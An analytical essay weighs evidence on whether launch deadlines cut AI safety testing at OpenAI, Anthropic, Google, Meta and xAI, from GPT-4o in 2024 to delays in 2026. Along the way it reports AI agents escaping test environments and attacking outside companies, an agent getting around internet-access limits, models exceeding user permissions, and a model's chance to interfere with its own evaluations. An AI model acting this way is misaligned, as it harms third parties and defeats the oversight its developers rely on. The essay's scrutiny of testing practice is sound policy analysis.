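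The evidence therefore fits one large drop in testing time after GPT-4 better than a continuing decline, and without GPT-4 there is no clear trend. GPT-4's six months may not have been a complete exception, since the people who spoke to the Financial Times remembered usually having several months. But no testing period has been reported for ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched while it was still working on GPT-4, so the two can't be compared.

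The table can't show whether testing was getting longer or shorter in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's "multiple weeks" with GPT-5.6 Sol may be longer than Apollo's 12 days with Opus 4.6, but the first figure is for a developer's own staff and the second is for an outside organisation. The testing periods missing from the table could have been long or short. For example, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra over its hacking ability, and some of that delay may have gone to testing.

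### Which version testers get

METR's access to OpenAI's models seems to have improved since 2023, even if it got no more time. ARC never had the final GPT-4, and METR evaluated o3 on earlier checkpoints, but METR got the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The former employee's 2025 criticism of checkpoints therefore doesn't apply to this evaluation. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about risks inside the company and gave it a guide to setting up the software around the model, which should have saved some time.

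OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after what it described as a successful repair of its safeguards against hacking requests. The UK AI Security Institute was unable to check that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. That is some reassurance, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the result.

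Testing earlier versions of a model can make a company's assessment more cautious if it also tests the final one. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on biology and chemistry tests, while others did better at hacking or working independently. For its final assessment, it combined the scores from all the versions and judged conservatively, often using the highest-scoring one. This reduces the risk of missing an ability that the last stage of training hid but didn't remove. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison if it had only early checkpoints.

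### Time pressure at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". A model with hostile goals could use this access to interfere with the tests meant to detect those goals.

Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's. That argument is partly circular, because some of the test results may have passed through systems that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. Anthropic also thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce such goals, a reason that doesn't depend on the repaired systems. But it warned that staff might start accepting code changes they didn't fully understand if "development timelines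 remain compressed".

A company has little reason to invent an admission like this, so it is good evidence that the team was short of time. But it doesn't show how many days the team had or whether earlier teams had more, since a team with two months of work would be rushed even with six weeks.

Anthropic also finished one piece of safety work after the launch. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, because its usual tests could no longer easily rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic added a link to the finished report on February 10, so customers had the model for five days before outsiders could read the company's full case that it was safe.

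### Smaller steps

A short window is less worrying if the new model differs only slightly from one that testers have already studied. METR evaluated GPT-5 and concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to let them automate AI research or copy themselves and escape control. It could build on that work when it examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming. METR called this model a "low-risk incremental improvement", partly because OpenAI had made no important changes to its design or training incentives. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes.

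In May 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance capabilities beyond it. Anthropic later made a similar comparison for Opus 5. The Opus 4.8 comparison is only as reassuring as the earlier test of Mythos Preview, and the length of that test is not established.

Small improvements can also add up over several releases, so an evaluator who relies on old results needs to do a full test from time to time, even if no single release seems to need one. Seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly four times that of the earlier model. The exact ratio means little, because METR didn't consider the newer figure robust and had changed its collection of tasks in between.

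Some of the later models were more than small steps. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 family "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". It also found that GPT-5.6, when working as a coding agent, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. This kind of problem can appear even when a model's abilities have barely changed, so a company can't use capability scores alone to decide how much testing a new version needs.

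### Faster tests

OpenAI's point about automation has become stronger since 2025. Before releasing Astra, the company retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned. It also ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated red-teaming systems. Every jailbreak that people find in one model can become an automatic test for the next, so testers can cover more in a day than they could in 2023.

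Automated testing predates 2025. OpenAI had already built automated tests for GPT-4 to compare checkpoints quickly and measure how often they produced hateful or dangerous text, but it still spent months testing the model with outside experts. So having automated tests can't by itself explain why later testers had only days, although having much better ones might.

Interpreting test results also takes time. When OpenAI ran its standard tests for forbidden content on GPT-5.5, one score for hate was unexpectedly low. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate forbidden text, and its rules allow such translation. Software can produce a score like this quickly, but a person without time to investigate it might miss a real problem or spend days fixing one that doesn't exist.

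Automation may have made routine testing much faster, but some automated tests had also become too easy. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's cyber tests that the company could no longer use them to track progress. The model had also roughly reached the limits of the automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available at the time or soon afterwards, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools. Anthropic expected to depend more on expert judgement in future.

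### What companies choose to disclose

Companies often say how much they tested a model but not for how long. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "conducted extensive safety evaluations". That could describe three days of intensive automated tests or three months of work by specialists.

Developers can also publish the information late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, but did not publish the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until August 8, almost three months later. METR and Apollo Research evaluated GPT-4o after the launch, so counting their evaluation days as pre-release testing would overstate how long the model was tested before release.

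Companies and their critics both have reasons to report some testing times and not others. A company gains from publicising a long test, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and has less reason to mention a short one. People who speak to newspapers are more likely to be unhappy with the time they had for testing. The table includes figures from both sources, so their average would mean very little. The 15 days for o3 and the dates for Opus 4.6 are more useful because the developers published them even though they were unflattering.

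Outside evaluators can't fill all the gaps. METR warned that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", and its report didn't give the evaluation's start and end dates. Publishing those dates for each model version would let readers compare evaluations while revealing almost nothing about how a model works.

### Shorter gaps between releases

The time between releases has also become shorter. In the 259 days after GPT-5, OpenAI released five more main models, an average of one every 52 days. A six-month testing window would have been longer than three of these gaps combined.

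Some updated models keep the same name. On August 6, 2026, four weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated version. People using the company's coding and work products kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update, distinguishes the two versions by month. METR evaluated the July version, so its findings would apply to the August version only as far as the two were alike.

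A company can release models often and still test each one for a long time, because it can test several at once. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while it was working on GPT-4. A company that released a model every 52 days and tested each for six months would usually have three or four in testing. After an initial wait, customers would get new models as often as before, but each would be about five and a half months older at release than if the company had tested it for 15 days. The company would also need several teams of testers, or outside organisations with enough staff to work on several models at the same time.

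Total testing time has probably fallen less than testing time per model. An evaluator who spent 15 days on each of seven models a year would test for 105 days, more than half the time of an evaluator who spent six months on one model. Dividing the work this way suits tests that the evaluator can repeat with little change. It is much worse for investigations that take several months to produce results, because the evaluator has to start again with each model.

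Evaluators can continue slow investigations after a release, as METR (2026) did in its review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. The review drew on METR's own measurements and preliminary results from unreleased tests. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 five weeks after METR published the review.

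## Whether commercial deadlines caused the cuts

To show that commercial deadlines shortened testing, we need testimony from someone who can connect the two, ideally an employee who asked for more time and was told the launch date wouldn't move. A few accounts come close, and most concern OpenAI.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. That July, the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed those tests into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three unnamed people said some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

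A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who was defending the company, confirmed the main facts in the anonymous complaints. He told the newspaper that the evaluations took one week. Unlike the critics, he considered that enough, but he said the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She acknowledged that the launch was stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

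The preparedness team had expected the problem. In April its representative agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to review the results.

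Much of this was sensible. The dry runs took work out of the critical week, and the fallback plan meant that a bad result could change which model customers got. But even a bad result would not have changed the launch date. That arrangement works well when a test gives a clear answer, but if a result is merely odd and testers need another week to understand it, they have to either call it alarming or disregard it.

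The single week was also only part of the testing. According to OpenAI, more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to various versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. About ten weeks of that came before the launch and about six weeks after it, when their findings could no longer affect the decision to release. OpenAI hurried the tests for catastrophic risk, which its new framework was meant to provide.

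Nobody quoted in the report explained why OpenAI chose that date, so the motives suggested here are inferences. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to launch before a rival did. OpenAI also offered the model to free users, so immediate sales probably weren't the only reason.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI's priorities under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, recalled that safety work was often "rushed and not very solid" because a product had to ship on time. Saunders's statement is better evidence for the fourth premise because he named deadlines as the cause. But he had resigned in February, so he must have been describing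 earlier products.

### A delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone create a biological weapon. The model was days from release, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this in a profile of him a few months later.

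Anthropic's specialists in dangerous capabilities tested the model with outside biosecurity experts during a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, while Amodei joined by video call. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

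Here the company delayed the launch for testing, which counts against the premise. But the main source for this account is the chief executive, and it reflects well on him. He would have been much less likely to describe a warning he hadn't acted on.

In Bloomberg's account, nobody ordered the staff to keep to the schedule, but they offered to give up sleep to meet it. If Amodei had accepted, the test would have been rushed, with no refused request or complaint for a journalist to find. So some of the effects of deadlines probably go unrecorded.

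The delay also cost Anthropic little. Its annualised revenue doubled to $2 billion in the four months to April 2025, a rise of about $8 million a day. If one model had caused all of that growth, delaying it by a day would have cost about $1 million in sales over seven weeks, or $8 million over a year. Amodei's main commercial risk was probably that investors would lose confidence just before they signed. The case shows that Anthropic would accept a delay of a few days, but not what it would do if testers asked for three months.

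Anthropic's extra testing took almost exactly as long as the GPT-4o tests that OpenAI's staff complained about. But Anthropic's team spent the time on one concern and could keep working until it had an answer, while OpenAI's team had to cover the whole framework by a fixed date.

Three months later, Anthropic faced a similar worry. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards than any earlier one, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic said it could relax them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. This approach lets a company keep its launch date even when its tests are inconclusive. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it shifts the burden of testing from the model to the safeguards.

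### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to strong reviews. According to the Wall Street Journal, which reported the memo, Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, four weeks after GPT-5.1.

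The Journal also reported that some employees had asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 to allow more time to improve it, and that executives overruled them. This does not support the fourth premise, because nothing in the Journal's account shows that anyone asked for more safety testing or that OpenAI shortened the testing. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week.

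The case still shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to keep to a planned date against the advice of people working on the model. They might have been more receptive to a team's request for more safety testing, or they might have refused that too.

The memo is better evidence of what kind of pressure OpenAI felt. Altman delayed several projects to free people for ChatGPT, including advertising, which would have brought in money from the free users. A company that mainly needed cash as soon as possible would probably not have delayed that project. OpenAI seems to have worried more about losing users to Google, which would have cost it revenue later.

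### Warnings about unmonitored tests

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 29, 2026) gives the most direct evidence linking haste to a release date. Some months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and OpenAI added no new security measures.

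The New York Times saw messages in which the employees raised these worries. It did not say whether the executives' answer was also in writing or the employees described it to reporters. It attributed the claim that nothing changed to the employees, whom it did not name. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In his published reply, he did not deny the exchange. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

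If the account is right, the release date took priority over a safety concern. The employees wanted OpenAI to watch the models more closely during testing, not to test them for longer. OpenAI could have failed to do this without cutting any testing days, so the length of its testing windows alone would not reveal this effect of the pressure it was under.

The report also doesn't establish whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The warnings came before the attack, but we don't know which measures the two employees proposed or whether those measures would have covered the evaluation in which the agents escaped. Two OpenAI employees said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly, which makes a single misunderstanding less likely.

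Other factors could explain part of the problem. Hacktron, a security company that had broken into OpenAI's systems, thought OpenAI still had the security practices of a start-up. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, another security firm, blamed four years of very fast growth and a focus on beating competitors. A company can neglect monitoring because it is disorganised, and a deadline then gives managers a reason not to fix it.

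### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's leaders and former staff testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The trial produced surprisingly little evidence about testing and release dates, though sworn testimony and cross-examination might have settled some of these disputes.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products, according to the Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024, and she left. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she also described a failure in which Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had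 evaluated it. Campbell didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to establish good habits before its models became more powerful.

This is first-hand testimony that a safety review came too late, but in the reported passage Campbell did not say a deadline was the reason. Microsoft, the company that went ahead, had enormous profits from other products and did not need Bing's revenue to buy computers.

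Murati testified about another review in her recorded deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. If she was right, Altman tried to avoid a review on false grounds. But her answer doesn't establish that the model skipped the review or that he was trying to meet a launch date.

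Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, an expert on charity governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reply assumed that Molo's account was true, so it isn't evidence for that account.

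Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in Musk v. Altman that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Because the case concerned a charity's mission, OpenAI's victory doesn't mean that a court found its testing adequate.

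### What Anthropic told investors

AI models now contribute to Anthropic's research, and the company warned in its prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. New models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to have enough time to test them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

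The warning is about what might happen in future, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has already cut a test short. It says testers would fall behind because AI had sped up the research that produces new models, not because of a launch date. Yet faster research doesn't force a company to release anything, and Anthropic could hold finished models until its testers caught up.

Anthropic gives its reason for not waiting elsewhere in the filing. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Together, the two statements support a version of the fourth premise in which competition sets the speed of research and testing has to keep up. The connection is an inference, though, because the statements come from separate parts of a long document.

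The company also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Commercial pressure could easily affect these decisions even if nobody cancels a test. A manager with a launch next week might be more willing to accept an ambiguous result than a manager with more time, and the system card would show a completed test in both cases.

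Anthropic also has some financial reasons to be careful. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it might discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". In the mathematical model of testing above, that expense is part of the share of the harm that the company bears.

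Money also limits safety work more directly. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic called this work "resource-intensive" in a draft of the prospectus and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. That figure covers all safety research, not just testing, and one week may not be typical, so it doesn't show whether testers were short of compute.

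### How strong the evidence is

The table shows separately whether a company cut or rushed safety work and whether it did so to meet a deadline. Reports often treat these as one question.

| Case | Was safety work cut or hurried? | Was a release date the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes; critics and a company representative agree on the single week | Yes; three unnamed people described the pressure, and the representative described planning around the date |
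| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | No; Anthropic delayed the release | Staff offered to hurry for the date, according to the chief executive |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Not established | Executives reportedly refused a delay, but for product improvements |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Yes; the newspaper saw written warnings, and unnamed staff said nothing changed | Yes, according to a reported answer from executives |
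| GPT-4 in India | Yes; a former employee testified that the review came too late | Not established |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Not established; the company warned about the future | Inference only |

GPT-4o and the monitoring emails are the only two cases with direct evidence on both questions. They both involve OpenAI and are about two years apart. The 2025 complaints about o3 came between them, and the Financial Times's sources also described hurried tests. Together, these accounts make it hard to believe that deadlines had no effect at OpenAI.

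Reported cases are a poor guide to how often commercial deadlines shorten safety testing. Employees contact reporters when something has gone wrong, and OpenAI has had more departures and lawsuits than its rivals, so more of its internal disputes have become public. Anthropic may have fewer such cases or may keep them private. Nobody has shown that the hurried GPT-4o tests missed a danger that longer tests would have caught, and even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

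### Developers with other sources of money

These cases are evidence that developers can cut safety work to meet launch dates, but not that they set those dates because they need to pay for compute. Rivalry alone might explain the dates, so developers who could pay for their chips without selling a model are a useful comparison.

Google, which can fund itself from advertising, is the best example. It launched its Bard chatbot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The following month, Bloomberg reported that staff who tried Bard before the launch had found serious faults, and that one had called it a pathological liar. The report drew on internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Bloomberg also reported that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled her team's risk evaluation, which concluded that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she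 had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

Google therefore seems to have hurried even though Bard was free and Google didn't need revenue from it. Its commercial motive was to protect its existing search business, which earns most of its advertising money, because people who put their questions to ChatGPT might stop using Google's search engine. Google would have had that motive even if chips cost nothing.

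Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published the first model card for it, a short kind of system card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental, and said it had already tested the model for safety. The delay is weak evidence that the testing was short, because Google may have finished testing and been slow to write it up. But outsiders had no way to check this while people were already using the model.

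The evidence about Meta is weaker. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which staff assess the risks of changes to its apps, which would let product teams release updates faster. Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for new and complicated ones. The plan shows that Meta values speed even with plenty of advertising money, but it reveals very little about how Meta tests frontier models, because the reviews mainly concern products such as Instagram.

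Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped a testing environment and attacked other computers, as The New York Times noted. Google and Meta don't depend on selling AI models, so a company can have such failures without relying on those sales.

xAI, the company Musk founded, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. One of xAI's advisers, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch. As with Gemini, the missing document doesn't prove that testing was missing.

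Musk said at the trial that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI suffered from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The general claim helped his case against OpenAI, but agreeing that it applied to xAI was an admission against his own company. He also said he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, as *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts. If he was telling the truth, the simplest explanation for the missing card may be that he paid little attention to such documents.

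xAI is also a less clean comparison than Google. It had little revenue of its own in 2025 and relied on investors, who presumably wanted to see it catch up with OpenAI. Sales of Grok weren't paying for its chips, but a successful launch could help it raise the money that did.

Google, Meta and xAI haven't disclosed testing times that could be compared with those for GPT-4 or o3. We can see that companies with other income launch early and publish late, but we can't tell whether they test for less time than OpenAI, which would be more useful to know.

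Companies also react to one another. Google hurried Bard out because of ChatGPT, which had begun as a free research preview and alarmed Google by attracting users long before it earned much. OpenAI later declared its code red because of a model from Google, which, unlike OpenAI, did not need the money. Developers who need revenue may still set the pace for richer ones, but these examples suggest that giving OpenAI and Anthropic all the money they wanted might not slow everyone down.

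Anthropic earns "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so if a shortage of money were the main reason for haste, it should have slowed down as it became richer. By mid-2026 it had built up its huge cash reserve, yet the gaps between its main releases had become shorter. This is a rough comparison, and it doesn't rule out financial pressure, because Anthropic's promises to buy compute had grown too. But it suggests that having enough money for current bills doesn't make a company slow its releases.

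Safe Superintelligence's founders planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI far more capable than people, and wrote that this would insulate their work from "short-term commercial pressures". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024, a month after GPT-4o launched and he left OpenAI. Investors gave it about $3 billion in its first year. The company is an exception to Amodei's claim that a company without customers can't raise money, though $3 billion is less than a fortieth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026 alone.

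Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it has no launch date that could cut its testing short. But outsiders also have no model to examine, so we can't tell whether the company tests more carefully than its rivals. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the plan might change because he saw value in letting the world see what powerful AI can do. If the company does release a model, it will have to choose a date while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are choosing theirs.

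## Delays the companies accepted

Companies with paying customers have also delayed releasing models, sometimes for months. These cases are the best evidence against the fourth premise, that the launch date takes priority when it conflicts with testing. They are also relevant to the third, since a company that accepted a delay would be expected to have lost something by it.

### The first Claude

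Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said the company held it back for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and didn't want to start a race.

OpenAI started the race instead, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023. This may have been the most expensive of the delays, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be the first company with a popular chatbot. But it had no customers to disappoint and no enormous compute contracts to pay for, so it wasn't yet relying on sales to fund training. The account also comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who gave it nearly three years later.

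### Four months with Mythos

In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). One concerned its Mythos-class models, which it first had in February. Because these models were unusually good at hacking, Anthropic let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards in place.

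Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch's index gives this some support. When Fable 5 came out in June, it scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If the February version was nearly as good as Fable 5, Anthropic could have been ahead for the weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. But Anthropic probably kept improving its models before the June release, so the February version may have been weaker.

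Lost sales are harder to find. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, most of which fell within the delay, and it made an operating profit. It kept selling Opus 4.6 and released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 while Mythos was off the market. It was also short of compute and might have struggled to serve its strongest model to everyone who wanted it. Anthropic could have earned even more with Mythos on general sale, but it gave up a lead in a quarter when its finances were strong enough to easily absorb any loss.

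The delay gave defenders a limited head start. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. An unauthorised group also got access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the blog Tech Trenches.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to. On August 18, the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.

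OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run restarted. The pause may have delayed Astra slightly, but it mostly affected models that customers had never seen.

A second, broader pause came after September 20, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

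Then, on September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

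This is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise. OpenAI had set a release month for its flagship model, but delayed the release after its staff found a problem. It did so six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, when OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to respond. The decision was easier because OpenAI could offer a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presented as close to Astra at a fifth of the cost.

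A pause doesn't necessarily give testers more time. OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations along with training. Anthropic had done something similar in August after its own models broke into outside organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Such a pause adds weeks before the next release, but part of that time goes to repairing the testing system.

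### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and gave only some customers access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Twelve days earlier, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reports. The timing suggests Google was being cautious, but it could also have been short of chips or wanted to try the model with a few large customers first.

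Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A Muse model had attacked another company during a test that summer. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so the example supported his argument that companies could be trusted to decide for themselves.

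Google and Meta can delay releases at less financial cost than OpenAI or Anthropic because they have advertising income. But they weren't the only companies to hold models back in 2026, so the need to sell models to pay for training looks like a weaker explanation of which companies hurry.

### What Anthropic put off in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports disagreed about what he had announced. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* described a delay in training, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a delay in release. Anthropic had in fact put off three different things:

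- *Training.* It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- *Release.* It had recently paused the general release of some new frontier models, because the filters that catch misuse weren't good enough for them.
- *Internal use.* It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

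*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly applies the six weeks to the release, although it quotes the passage in which Amodei treats the release pause separately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the six weeks from the release pause, and adds that Anthropic had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in the meantime.

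Amodei said that no security incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, also describes new, highly restricted computing clusters and more than 18,000 security problems Anthropic had found and fixed in its internal systems.

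In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Anthropic now had a list of uses for it, which is a fuller answer than usual. But it can't use the six weeks to test the next model, because that model doesn't exist yet. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will slow down to improve security and training. Anthropic will decide separately whether to give its testers longer with the finished model, later in 2027 when a launch is near.

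Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, so the length of the delay rests on the company's word. There is good reason to believe some delay happened, though, because Anthropic had already told investors about one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company wrote that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model to improve its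 defences against theft.

That was almost certainly the same delay. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26, so it had decided on the delay before it sold its shares, when a worrying disclosure could still have cost it money.

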